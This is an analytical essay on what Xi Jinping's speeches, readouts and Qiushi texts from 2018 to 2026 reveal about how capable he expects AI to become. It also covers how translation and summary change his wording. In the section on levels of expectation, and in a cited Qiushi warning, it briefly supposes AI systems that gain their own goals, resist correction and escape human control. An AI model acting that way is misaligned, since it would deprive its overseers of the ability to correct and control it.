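# What Xi Jinping's remarks on AI reveal about the capabilities he expects

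## What would it mean for Xi Jinping to expect superhuman AI?

Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, has spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018, in most detail in closed meetings with senior officials. On 17 July 2026 he appeared in person for the first time at the World AI Conference, a yearly gathering in Shanghai. In his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" and later said that AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity."

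The two remarks are hard to reconcile, since people don't usually ask how to get along with a tool. The Chinese text, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), makes this slightly easier. In it, the question begins "when machines begin to think" (当机器开始思考), and the sentence about the tool says what AI ought to become, so Xi was stating a wish, not describing the technology. That wish doesn't show how capable he thinks the machines will be, because a leader could want a trusted tool whether he expects better factory software or expects, and fears, machines cleverer than any person.

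On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, US President Donald Trump said the two had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Which guardrails Xi would accept depends partly on how capable he expects AI to become.

### Why his words bind officials, and how they come out

Xi holds three posts. As General Secretary he heads the Communist Party, and as chairman of its Central Military Commission he commands the armed forces, which formally serve the Party rather than the country. Foreign audiences usually know him as President, a head-of-state position with limited responsibilities. The Party post matters most. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Political System* (2026) explains that the Party leader outranks the government counterpart at every level, down to small towns. In its *Communique of the Fifth Plenary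 Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), adopted on 29 October, the CPC Central Committee, the Party's leading body, again described Xi as its "core" and called for full implementation of the doctrine that bears his name.

Xi's speeches function almost as instructions to officials. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025) reports that lower Party committees must hold regular study meetings and that provincial members face inspections and examinations on how well they have studied. Party rules also require checks that new regulations agree with authoritative decisions, including the growing body of Xi's speeches. *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* (Hart, 2021) gives an example involving blockchain, the record-keeping method behind cryptocurrencies. In June 2021, the industry ministry and the internet regulator issued guidance on blockchain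 that cited a speech Xi had given on the subject in October 2019.

He had given that speech at a Politburo study session, where he has also made most of his detailed remarks on AI. The Politburo is the Party's leadership group of about two dozen people. At a study session, its members hear an expert lecture, discuss it and then listen to a speech by Xi. Hart counted 151 sessions between 2002, when the practice began, and mid-2021, or about eight a year. Two have been mainly about AI, in October 2018 and on 25 April 2025.

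Accounts differ on how much the Politburo learns from its collective study sessions. The Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) describes them as a way to obtain expert input and refine the leaders' thinking. *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), a brief from the National University of Singapore, argues that under Xi they have become more a venue for "policy signalling or political charade" than for learning. The way the sessions are prepared supports the second view. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, Party staff work with the lecturer until the talk fits the leader's priorities, there can be three dress rehearsals, and one professor reported more than three months of work for a session in 2013. So a session on AI is good evidence that Xi considers the subject a priority and wants officials to hear his line on it, but poor evidence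 that the lecture changed what he believes.

The public gets a readout, an official news summary usually from Xinhua, the state news agency, but doesn't see the lecture or a transcript. Xinhua's report was the fullest public account of each of the two AI sessions, according to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of specialists' comments on the 2025 session. *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, prints full or edited texts of some speeches months later, but the summary is the only public record of many of Xi's remarks.

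Much of the language in a readout consists of set phrases (*tifa*, 提法), approved wordings that officials and state media repeat unchanged. According to the China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012), the Party uses them "deliberately, never profligately". Wang describes a Party group in the 1980s that had already agreed on the substance of a political reform but spent two more days debating what to call it. In another of Wang's examples, the leadership signalled a change in economic policy in 2013 by calling the role of markets in allocating resources "decisive" instead of "fundamental". Lower officials then repeat the new wording verbatim to show loyalty, a practice called *biaotai* (表态).

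Xi's repetition of a set phrase reveals little about his own views, because the system produces repetition, but a change in the phrase reveals more. In the DigiChina collection, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, note that the demand for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI appeared in 2018 and again in 2025. The description of AI's risks as "unprecedented" was new for the Chinese leadership in 2025. Even new wording is uncertain evidence, however. Wang objects to inferences from how often a term occurs in a single speech, and quotes two China specialists' complaint about readers who treat the Party's words "as though leaders are simply saying things."

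### Four levels of expectation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. This is close to the informal definition in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which takes the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult" as its standard. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, means AI that exceeds the best humans across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a higher bar, a system more capable than large organizations of people. The lower bar is fairer for judging Xi's expectations, because a leader who expected machines to outthink every individual would already expect something extraordinary.

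His possible expectations then fall into four levels, and a speaker at each of them would tend to talk differently.

1. *A useful industrial tool.* AI makes factories, hospitals and offices work better, as good software does. Someone who expects this much talks about applications, productivity, data, chips and trained staff. The dangers he names are those of any new product, such as fraud, leaked personal data, faulty output and dependence on foreign suppliers. He wants AI under control in the sense in which he wants the power grid under control.

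2. *A general-purpose technology on the scale of steam or electricity.* AI reorganizes the whole economy, and countries that master it early pull ahead. A speaker at this level reaches for the industrial revolutions, as Xi did in Shanghai when he led up to AI by way of the steam engine, electric power and the internet. He worries about lost jobs and about a widening gap between rich and poor countries. Machines are still things that people use.

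3. *Human-level general AI.* Machines can do nearly any mental work that a person can. Someone who expects this would probably name it or describe it, and might set a date for it or order research towards it. He would also have trouble avoiding a question that the comparison with steam lets him skip, namely what people will do for a living when there is no other kind of office work for them to move into.

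4. *Systems beyond humans that might escape control.* Here the speaker talks about machines that surpass human intelligence, improve themselves, acquire aims of their own or resist correction. He treats human control as a problem that nobody has yet solved, where a speaker at the lower levels treats it as a rule for officials to enforce. He may even want limits on how capable the systems become.

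The lower two levels describe AI's effect on the economy and the upper two describe what it can do, so a person can believe one from each pair. Genewein and colleagues, for example, mention the possibility that AGI turns out to be a "normal technology", whose effects are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and come slowly enough for societies to adapt. A leader who privately expected superintelligence might also compare AI to electricity in public, because the comparison is familiar and not alarming. Xi's use of the comparison therefore shows that he expects AI to be at least a very important technology, but it doesn't rule out that he expects more.

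The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, does not place a speaker at the third level unless he also says something about matching human abilities. The term can also mean merely general-purpose AI, a system that handles many tasks where older ones handled one. A translator's note from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that Chinese writers usually intend this weaker sense. The ambiguity affects the best-known official use of the term, in an April 2023 Politburo readout that promoted the development of 通用人工智能 for the first time, according to GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. A couple of months later, an opinion piece in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained the term by contrasting it with "specialized AI", according to the sceptic's side of a debate in ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?*

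Talk of losing control of AI reaches the fourth level only when the speaker ties it to machines of superior ability, because a program does not have to be cleverer than people to escape its operators. Computer worms have done it for decades. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's most authoritative journal, ran an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could form goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, jacquesthibs reports. Xi did not write the article, but it shows that such warnings can now appear in *Qiushi*, so a simple taboo is a less likely explanation for their absence from his own remarks.

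### Belief, instruction and signal

A speech by Xi can be evidence about what he believes, what he wants Chinese officials to do, and what he wants foreigners to think. Most disputes over his AI remarks come from treating evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

The instruction is the easiest to read because there are set phrases for it. But a government can tell officials to prepare for something without expecting it to happen. The Takshashila Institution explains that Party discourse has a standard name, "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), for working towards the best outcome while preparing for the worst. On 25 April 2025, the day of the AI study session, the Politburo also met on the economy and told officials to strengthen their bottom-line thinking there. That did not necessarily mean it expected an economic collapse. Similarly, a prudent government might order early-warning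 systems for AI even if it thought the danger remote.

The message to foreigners is most prominent in speeches like the one in Shanghai, where Xi was "addressing both the nation and the world", as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing gains more from showing foreign audiences that it shares their concerns about safety. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". Xi could want to reassure foreign audiences whatever he privately thought about superintelligence.

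Belief is the hardest of the three to determine. According to Wang, Party leaders settle their differences internally and publish the agreed result, so a public text may reflect a compromise among drafters more than Xi's own view of the future. Xi's standing makes it unlikely that a major speech contradicts what he thinks, but the speech could still leave out much of his thinking.

A remark by Xi, however dramatic, is evidence that he expects superhuman AI only if he would have been less likely to make it without that expectation. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that Xi expects superhuman AI. A phrase that is four times as likely to come from a leader who expects it as from one who doesn't should raise that estimate to 50 percent. A phrase that both leaders would be equally likely to use should leave it at 20 percent. "Safe, reliable,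 and controllable" seems close to the second kind, since it suits a chatbot, a driverless car or a superintelligence. A statement that machines will outgrow human understanding would be stronger evidence, because a leader who thought of AI as factory equipment would have little reason to make it.

In DigiChina's collection on the 2025 session, Helen Toner of CSET points out that the readout mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. She adds that it doesn't mention large language models or generative AI either, although Chinese agencies had been writing rules for generative AI. Because the readout leaves out technology that was already in use and under regulation, the omission of superhuman AI is weak evidence about whether Xi expects it.

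Analysts interpret the same remarks differently. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that the Party wants AGI as a "sovereign capability" and pursues it alongside practical applications, while Chan (2026) testified to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful tool, not to achieve AGI. Lu sees a subtle but real change in Xi's posture on AI's dangers in his July 2026 speeches, whereas Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the worry, common among AI safety researchers abroad, that advanced systems may pursue goals their makers never intended.

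## How do his words reach the public, and what is lost in summary and translation?

On 20 January 2026 Xi addressed provincial and ministerial officials at the Central Party School in Beijing. The public got a Xinhua readout that day, a Xinhua feature four days later, a text in *Qiushi* at the end of April, and various English press reports. According to the feature, he called AI "epoch-making". The *Qiushi* text does not contain that word, and its sentence about AI is much milder. A reader who wants to know how capable Xi expects AI to become has to decide which version to trust, and the same problem arises with most of what he has told officials behind closed doors.

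### Which texts are closest to what he said

| Kind of source, closest first | What the reader gets | Who puts it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full text of a public speech | The prepared text, which an audience also heard | The government, in Chinese and English |
| 2. Booklet | The text of a major speech, within days | People's Publishing House |
| 3. Text in *Qiushi* | A first-person text, after months of possible editing | The Party's theory journal |
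| 4. Letter | Wording he signed, but only a few formal sentences | Xinhua, whole or in summary |
| 5. Readout | A third-person summary built from his phrases | Xinhua |
| 6. Collective Party document | Wording the leadership agreed on | The Central Committee or Politburo |
| 7. Press paraphrase | A journalist's wording, with fragments of his | Newspapers and websites |

Xi's published texts don't credit a speechwriter, so outsiders can't tell how much of the phrasing is his own. Below the January speech, *Qiushi*'s website lists a web editor, two proofreaders and a final checker, but nobody who wrote or shortened Xi's text. So "his own words" can only mean words he delivered or signed.

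Of Xi's remarks on AI, the July 2026 keynote in Shanghai reached the public with the least lost. The official English translation, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), came out the same day as the Chinese, and a provincial foreign affairs office posted the text in both languages side by side. Several heads of government and the UN Secretary-General had heard him speak, so editors had little room to change anything afterwards.

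Booklets of his speeches appear nearly as fast. Xinhua's *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026) announced one on 14 July, six days after Xi spoke to a large gathering of scientists and engineers in Beijing. *Qiushi* took about three months to publish the speech of 20 January and about four to publish another from 30 January, so its editors had far more time to alter the text.

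Some editions label how complete each text is. In 2023 the Party's history and literature institute issued a volume of 50 of Xi's texts on science and technology. An official guide to the volume marks some as speeches and others as the main part (主要部分), the main points (要点) or an excerpt (节录). It marks none of the six speeches from Politburo study sessions as complete; three are main parts and three are main points. The October 2018 speech on AI appears only as main points, more than four years after Xi gave it.

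Even a letter from Xi that is printed in full can tell a reader very little, because such letters have room for a set phrase or two but hardly for an argument about where a technology is heading. The study materials that contain the guide also include the full text of a letter he sent in 2023 to students and teachers in Macau who had worked on a satellite. It consists of a greeting and two short paragraphs of congratulation and encouragement. His reply to a group of Central Asian students appears there only in summary.

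Readouts are an imperfect record of what Xi said. *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives one in Chinese and English. Most of its paragraphs open with "Xi Jinping pointed out" or "Xi Jinping emphasized", followed by a summary mostly without quotation marks, so readers can't tell where his sentences stop and the summarizer's begin. Since the sessions serve partly to signal priorities to lower officials, a summary would naturally keep the instructions and drop much of the reasoning behind them.

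Collective documents are the Party's words even when Xi strongly influences them. In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted its proposals for the five-year plan that runs to 2030. According to a commentary by Xinhua (2026), Xi led the drafting, which drew on ideas from many sides and went through repeated rewording. Xi told officials that he had several times set requirements for the drafting. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that he also gave the meeting an explanation of the draft in his own name. Where a plan and an explanation both touch on AI, the explanation is the better guide to what he thinks.

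This ranking measures how close each source is to his words, not to his thinking. The Shanghai keynote is his most exact text on AI, but he gave it to foreign leaders whose support he wanted for a new China-initiated organization. At a Politburo session, his listeners have to carry out what he asks, so he has more reason to be specific, but the public usually sees only a summary. *Qiushi* texts of closed speeches are therefore especially valuable, because they give something close to the full wording of what he told an internal audience.

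### One speech, two versions

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", technologies that Beijing hopes will become large businesses. Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, gave the lecture, and Xi spoke afterwards. Xinhua published a readout within a day, and *Qiushi* printed the speech on 1 June. Both versions have a passage on governance near the end, where their wording on risk differs.

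| | Readout, January | *Qiushi*, June |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 防范相关风险: "guard against related risks" | 技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用: "technology getting out of control, ethical breaches and data abuse" |
| Systems to build | None | 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应: "technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" |

The passage has six characters in the readout and 37 in Xi's *Qiushi* text, but the wording on either side is the same in both. Just before it, Xi asks for scientific and effective regulation. Just after it, he asks the authorities to leave industry free enough to be lively while still managing it well.

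The readout also left out much that had nothing to do with risk. In *Qiushi*, Xi claims that China's future industries are in the world's first tier overall, but admits to many weak spots. He tells local governments not to start projects just because everyone else is doing so. In *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), an English version published by the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism, he also warns them against recklessly "burning money" and calls for "extraordinary measures" to end dependence on technologies that foreigners can cut off. He ends by telling officials who don't follow technology that they are like the blind men feeling an elephant. The readout's drafters cut all of this, boasts as well as admissions, which looks more like ordinary compression than an effort to hide fears about technology.

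*Qiushi*'s editors could also have added the list of risks during the four months after the event, perhaps because the subject had become more pressing. The readout and the *Qiushi* text share the wording on either side of the list, but they would do so whether the readout cut the list or the editors inserted it later. A cut is the simpler explanation, given how much else the readout left out. Xi therefore probably, but not certainly, warned on 30 January of technology getting out of control.

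Xi's remark covers more than AI. The fields he lists are quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and sixth-generation mobile networks. The headline "Xi fears runaway AI" would go beyond the text, since an engineered microbe could also get out of control. What 失控 ("loss of control") means in his remarks on AI itself is a separate question.

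The comparison matters most for the sessions of October 2018 and April 2025, which have no fuller text to check. If six characters could stand for three named dangers and a set of warning systems, then the absence of a particular fear from a readout is very weak evidence that Xi didn't voice it. But that doesn't justify assuming he voiced the fear a reader expected to find, since a vague phrase could equally stand for leaked data and faulty products.

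This problem affects the 2018 session more than the 2025 one. The 2025 session was about AI's development and regulation, so risk was part of its announced subject. Its readout kept some detail on risk, including calls for new laws and for monitoring of technological risks (CSET, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, 2025). The record for 2018 is less detailed. A later summary, in the official guide to the 2023 volume, describes Xi's 2018 speech in terms of original research, core technology, industry and people's daily lives. The readout included the demand for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, but the guide doesn't mention safety, so someone who knew the speech only through the guide could conclude that Xi saw no dangers in AI in 2018.

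### Did he call AI "epoch-making"?

Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), a technology news article, reports that on 20 January Xi described AI as an "epoch-making technological transformation", and credits the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. The headline of TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026) went further and attributed to him the claim that AI "can change the human race".

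The phrase is not in the commentaries on the speech that Xinhua and the *People's Daily* published on 20 and 21 January. It surfaced on 24 January in a long Xinhua feature on the seminar. As the research firm Trivium China (2026) noticed, Xinhua disclosed there that the balance between developing AI and containing its security risks had been a prominent topic at the event. The feature also quotes Xi directly. He says that AI, quantum technology and biotechnology are emerging together and that AI is the most eye-catching of them. He adds that it "is regarded as" (被认为是) another epoch-making (划时代) technological change, after the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Hong Kong report probably drew on this feature.

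The press versions dropped "is regarded as", so a view that Xi attributed to unnamed others became his own description. He evidently didn't object to the view, since he was using it to impress officials, but repeating a common opinion is a weaker commitment than stating it as one's own. Tom's Hardware also reported that he called AI comparable to quantum computing and biotechnology, when he had singled it out from them. That change weakens his claim, whereas dropping the attribution strengthens it. The quotation also contains nothing about changing the human race.

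The *Qiushi* version of the speech contains neither the quotation nor the word 划时代. In it, Xi names AI as the leading example of a new technological revolution that is producing new ways of living and working, and adds that it brings "some potential hidden dangers" (一些潜在隐患).

Xi almost certainly said the "epoch-making" line. Xinhua's reporters would hardly invent a quotation from him, and other quotations in the feature match *Qiushi* almost word for word, including a remark that economic and social development can't have one leg longer than the other. The feature also contains quotations that *Qiushi* shortened or reworded. In one, Xi warns officials against throwing away old industries, then explains that by "old" he doesn't mean backward; *Qiushi* kept the warning and dropped the explanation. In another, he recalls hearing foreign politicians praise China's five-year plans at diplomatic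 events, which *Qiushi* turned into a general statement that the international community admires them. *Qiushi* could easily have cut or reworded the "epoch-making" line too.

It is therefore reasonable to quote the line as Xinhua's report of what Xi said, with "is regarded as" left in, but it would be a mistake to treat it as settled doctrine, because the version that officials now study doesn't contain it. The line's status matters little, since Xi made the same comparison with steam, electricity and the internet in a Shanghai speech six months later, and nobody disputes the text of that speech.

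Straight after the quotation comes a less famous passage that is easier to misuse. In it, the reporters write that misapplied AI and similar technologies could lead to false information, data theft and even a risk of technology getting out of control (技术失控). This passage is outside the quotation marks and may be either a paraphrase of Xi or the reporters' own gloss, so it can't count as his words. But it shows that the expression was already in Xinhua's coverage of Xi six days before the session of 30 January, which makes it a little less likely that *Qiushi*'s editors added it to his speech afterwards.

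### What changes in English

Official translators also choose what to include. The Chinese headline on the April 2025 readout of Xi's remarks has three parts: self-reliance, a focus on applications, and healthy and orderly development. Xinhua's English headline, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), keeps only the third. The English article includes the other two, but a foreign reader who skims it will think Xi is mainly concerned with order, and miss that the Chinese headline puts ending dependence on foreigners first.

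The word 安全 causes more lasting trouble because it means both "safety" and "security", which English speakers who work on AI usually separate. Safety concerns harm that a system causes by itself, through error or unintended aims, while security concerns people who attack the system or use it to attack others. In April 2025 Xinhua reported Xi as calling for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) gives the second of his four questions in Shanghai in July 2026 as "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" Sinocism's translation of the keynote, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses "safety" in the same question. Elsewhere the ministry's report uses "secure", "safety and security" and "safe,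 secure".

A researcher who counted English words could thus conclude that Xi moved from "safety" in 2025 to "security" in 2026, although the Chinese word was 安全 both times. The surrounding words are a better guide to his meaning. In the *Qiushi* text of the January seminar, Xi pairs 安全 with development and then invokes his doctrine of national security, so "security" is clearly the right translation. Nothing in the question about algorithms and decisions suggests an attacker, so "safety" seems the more natural reading there. But 安全 covers both meanings, and Xi may not have chosen between them.

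CSET's translators usually take 通用人工智能 to mean general-purpose AI, a weaker sense than AGI, but two other CSET specialists, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, hold that it means AGI. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, they trace the term to the researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for what his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularizing in English as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

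Hannas and Chang are persuasive about the origin of the term and about any document that prints the English abbreviation, but less so about political texts, which seldom include it. The term's meaning has also become looser with use. A draft paper on AI governance by Tsinghua University and Alibaba begins with the possibility that large language models will take AI from specialized to general-purpose (通用化). In the same sentence, it treats this as a leap from weak AI to "strong AI (通用人工智能)", as though a system that does many things already matched a person. Officials who read such papers may not separate the two ideas either.

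The ambiguity between "general-purpose AI" and "AGI" matters less for Xi's own remarks than it might seem. The April 2023 readout that used the term recorded a Politburo meeting, so it is a collective document, and neither of the January 2026 speeches in *Qiushi* contains the term. Writing that "Xi called for AGI" on the basis of the 2023 readout treats general-purpose AI as AGI and attributes the Politburo's position to Xi personally.

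The official English question, "How to get along with thinking machines?", implies that such machines already exist. But Xi's opening clause in Chinese, 当机器开始思考 ("when machines begin to think"), could describe the present or the future, because Chinese verbs have no tense.

The other three questions are about what to do when algorithms take part in decisions, when technology challenges ethics and when the gap between rich and poor countries keeps widening. All of that is happening now, so Xi probably also meant that machines are already starting to think. If so, the official English is less misleading than it first appears, though it drops the sense of a beginning. Neither version of the question implies that machines think better than people do. The verb for getting along, 相处, is striking because Chinese speakers ordinarily use it of people who live or work together, but it describes a relationship,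 not relative ability.

### Rules for reading a quotation from Xi

1. Look for the Chinese and see whose sentence it is. Words inside quotation marks, or in a text under his name, count as his. Words that follow "Xi emphasized" in a readout are a summary. Anything a reporter adds after the quotation marks close belongs to the reporter.

2. Give two dates, one for the speech and one for the text. "On 30 January, according to the version *Qiushi* printed in June" lets a reader see that editors had four months to work on it.

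3. If two versions exist, treat wording that appears in both as firm and wording that appears in only one as probable. By this rule the call on 30 January for effective regulation is firm, and the list of dangers is probable.

4. Don't argue from what a readout leaves out. An omission from a *Qiushi* text counts for a little more, but the "epoch-making" line shows that such texts can also lose things he said.

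5. Keep the hedges and the subject. "AI is regarded as epoch-making" is not "AI is epoch-making", and a danger he attributes to future industries in general isn't a statement about AI alone.

6. Never rest a conclusion on "safety", "security", "AGI" or "thinking machines" in English. Check the Chinese term and the words that stand near it.

7. Attribute a plan, communique or Politburo decision to the Party, unless Xi repeats the wording in a speech of his own.

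## What did he say about AI before ChatGPT?

On 31 October 2018, just over four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Xi convened the Politburo to study artificial intelligence. It was the first time he had done so, according to the South China Morning Post's *Develop and control*. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on an expert committee for the government's 2017 AI plan, lectured on the state of the technology and where it was heading. Xi then gave a speech. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) provides Xinhua's readout of it in English.

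### The lead goose

Xi called AI a strategic technology leading the current scientific and industrial revolution, with a strong "lead goose" (头雁) effect. The lead goose in a flock shields the birds behind it from the wind and sets their course. Huanqiu, a Chinese state news site, quotes Xi's sentence and applies the image to a steel mill in Liaoning, where digital systems raised labour productivity by 65 percent. The comparison is about what AI does for other industries and leaves open how capable AI itself will become.

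He went on to list AI's new characteristics, among them deep learning, cooperation between people and machines, and "autonomous operation" (自主操控). The last term can describe a drone or a driverless car, so it doesn't necessarily mean a machine that acts on its own wishes. Xi reused the whole list in a conference letter the following May, so it was closer to a stock description of the field than a forecast.

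Xi wanted Chinese scientists to enter the "no man's land" (无人区) at the frontier of AI and make "transformative and disruptive breakthroughs" in theories, methods, tools and systems. He did not name human-level AI as a goal, though this part of the readout comes nearest to an order to pursue it. A government that only wanted to stop copying foreign inventions would use the same words. Xi next demanded that the key technologies of AI be "firmly grasped in our own hands," which supports that reading. He thought China could succeed partly because it had huge amounts of data and a huge market for trying things out.

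Much of the rest of the 2018 speech is about uses for AI. Xi said it should raise productivity in farming, manufacturing and services, and he wanted it in schools, hospitals, housing, transport, sport, care for the elderly and domestic service. He told officials to develop systems that would predict what the public needs, support policing and help governments make decisions. In Shanghai in 2026, he would ask how to keep things safe once such algorithms take part in decisions.

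### "Safe, reliable and controllable" in 2018

Xi discusses risk in two sentences near the end of the readout. In the first, he tells officials to study and prevent the potential risks of AI, protect the people's interests and national security, and "ensure that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable." In the second, he asks for research on legal, ethical and social questions, and for laws, institutions and moral principles to keep AI's development healthy.

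The Chinese original of the formula is 安全、可靠、可控. Yang Xiujun of Shanghai University quotes Xi's sentence with those words in a 2024 article on Xi's AI doctrine, citing the *People's Daily* of 1 November 2018, the day after the session. DigiChina translates 安全 as "secure", while later translations use "safe". The State Council, China's cabinet, had used the formula before Xi, calling for the "safe, reliable and controllable" development of AI in its plan of July 2017.

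Xi was already using the formula when AI mostly recognized faces, transcribed speech and steered test cars, though people often read it as a response to the powerful systems of recent years. So its return at the end of the risk passage in CSET's translation of the 2025 readout isn't enough to show that he had come to expect more powerful AI.

### A longer version, with Stephen Hawking in it

No complete text of the 2018 speech is public, but the readout can be checked against a long selection of Xi's remarks on science. An office running a political study campaign in one city's science and technology system compiled the selection in April 2023. Most of its entry for 31 October 2018 matches the readout, but its two paragraphs on risk are much fuller than the readout's two sentences.

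In the first paragraph, Xi says that AI, like other technological advances, is a "double-edged sword" (双刃剑) that could change the structure of employment, strain the law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge international norms. He cites the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that the rise of powerful AI may be the best thing for humanity or the worst. He concludes that China must prepare and make sure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. In the second paragraph, he admits that Chinese research on AI safety is relatively weak and that policy and law lag behind. He asks for a system to supervise and evaluate AI safety, studies of AI's effect on national security and state secrets, and a mechanism for monitoring and early warning.

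These paragraphs are probably genuine, but they are less authoritative than the readout because the compilers cite no publication for them. The second one ends with a sentence that is also in the readout, and the list of harms follows the 2017 plan almost word for word, as a speech drafted by officials might. A local office would have had little reason to falsely attribute a British physicist's words to Xi, and would have risked a lot by doing so. The readout's brief mention of "potential risks" also looks like a summary of a longer passage, and Xi's January 2026 speech on future industries was condensed in much the same way.

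If the paragraphs are genuine, they make his later warnings look less new. In the DigiChina forum on the 2025 session, Wagner and Zhou describe Xi's call for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response as a new phrase, and trace similar mechanisms to ethics guidelines from 2021. According to the compilation, Xi had already asked for monitoring and warning in 2018, but not emergency response. He asked for a similar warning system in January 2019, in a speech on major risks that covered several technologies.

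The Hawking line is the only remark from these years that touches on the fourth level of expectation, systems that surpass humans and might escape control. Hawking had told a Chinese audience in 2017 that powerful AI could be "either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity." The South China Morning Post asked in the headline of *Stephen Hawking’s question to China* whether AI would "help or destroy the human race". So by 2018 Xi, or at least his drafters, knew the argument that AI might be catastrophic, and one of them thought it suitable for the Politburo.

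The quotation is only weak evidence that Xi believed the claim. He was repeating a celebrity's already well-known remark, and he had just compared AI to other technological advances. A leader who expected AI only to improve factories could have used the line to hold his listeners' attention, though one who took the possibility seriously would be somewhat more likely to use it.

Gao, the lecturer, did take it seriously, at least later. Three years after lecturing to Xi and the Politburo, he co-wrote a paper for a Chinese engineering journal on the dangers of "strong AI" (强人工智能), which the paper equates with AGI. It opens with the statement that humanity may face major safety risks in an era of strong AI. Gao and his co-authors worry about models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and conscious machines that people can't control. Gao may have raised some of this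 in 2018, but the lecture isn't public, and the Party's staff may well have steered it towards industry.

### Usually one technology among several

Five months before the study session, on 28 May 2018, Xi spoke to members of China's national academies of science and engineering. *Qiushi* printed part of the speech almost three years later, and DigiChina translated it as *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (2021). Xi mentions AI twice in that text. He puts it first in a list of new information technologies, before quantum information, mobile communications, the internet of things and blockchain, and he later asks for the internet, big data and AI to merge with the "real economy", meaning industries that produce goods and services. He also counts a Chinese-designed chip for deep learning among the country's achievements, in a passage that *Qiushi* left out but the 2023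 compilation includes.

In May 2018, Xi was worried about China's dependence on foreigners. The US government was showing that it might cut Chinese companies off from key components, and he complained that China still lacked high-end chips, basic software and basic algorithms of its own. He told the academicians that core technologies can't be had by asking, buying or begging (要不来、买不来、讨不来). He described a rare historical opportunity and a severe challenge, which was that China might fall further behind. The published text has nothing about AI being dangerous in itself.

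AI usually appeared as one item in a list. The compilation contains ten domestic speeches and instructions from January 2018 to early September 2020 that mention AI, not counting letters to conferences, some of which were about AI. The compilers included only some of his remarks, so the true number is probably higher.

| Date | Occasion | Place of AI in his remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2018 | Hainan's 30th anniversary as a province | Last of five technologies to merge with the real economy |
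| 20–21 April 2018 | National conference on cybersecurity | Last of three technologies to merge with the real economy |
| 28 May 2018 | The two academies | First of five new information technologies |
| 31 October 2018 | Politburo study session | Main subject |
| 21 January 2019 | Seminar on major risks | First of six fields that need legislation |
| 25 January 2019 | Politburo study session on the media | A tool for producing and spreading news |
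| September 2019 | Instruction for cybersecurity week | First of three technologies to promote and regulate |
| 24 October 2019 | Politburo study session on blockchain | First of three technologies to combine with blockchain |
| 2 March 2020 | Meeting on Covid-19 research | First of two tools for tracing the virus |
| 20 August 2020 | Meeting on the Yangtze delta | Last of three industries that need breakthroughs |

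Before ChatGPT, AI was the main subject of one in ten of Xi's remarks that mentioned it. From May 2018 onwards, it came first in most of his lists of technologies. This fits his description of AI as a "lead goose", but the order of a list is weak evidence.

Two of these occasions are more informative than the rest. At the session on the media, Xi told the Politburo to explore using AI to gather, produce and distribute news, and to use "mainstream values" to steer the algorithms (用主流价值导向驾驭“算法”). "Mainstream" here means approved by the Party. He meant the algorithms that choose what people read, and steering them was part of guiding public opinion. An official who heard this would have understood controlling AI as a political task that the Party already knew how to do.

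Xi gave much the same speech at the 2019 session on blockchain as at the 2018 session on AI. In both, he said China should lead in theory, take the high ground in innovation and master the core technology, then use it in schools, health care and services for the elderly while studying the security risks. He even used the same Chinese phrase about building "many kinds of high-level training platforms." Few people now think blockchain was about to transform civilization, so most of the enthusiasm in the AI speech should count for little as evidence of high expectations. But he ranked AI higher, saying that it was leading the new round of technological change, whereas blockchain "plays an important role" in it.

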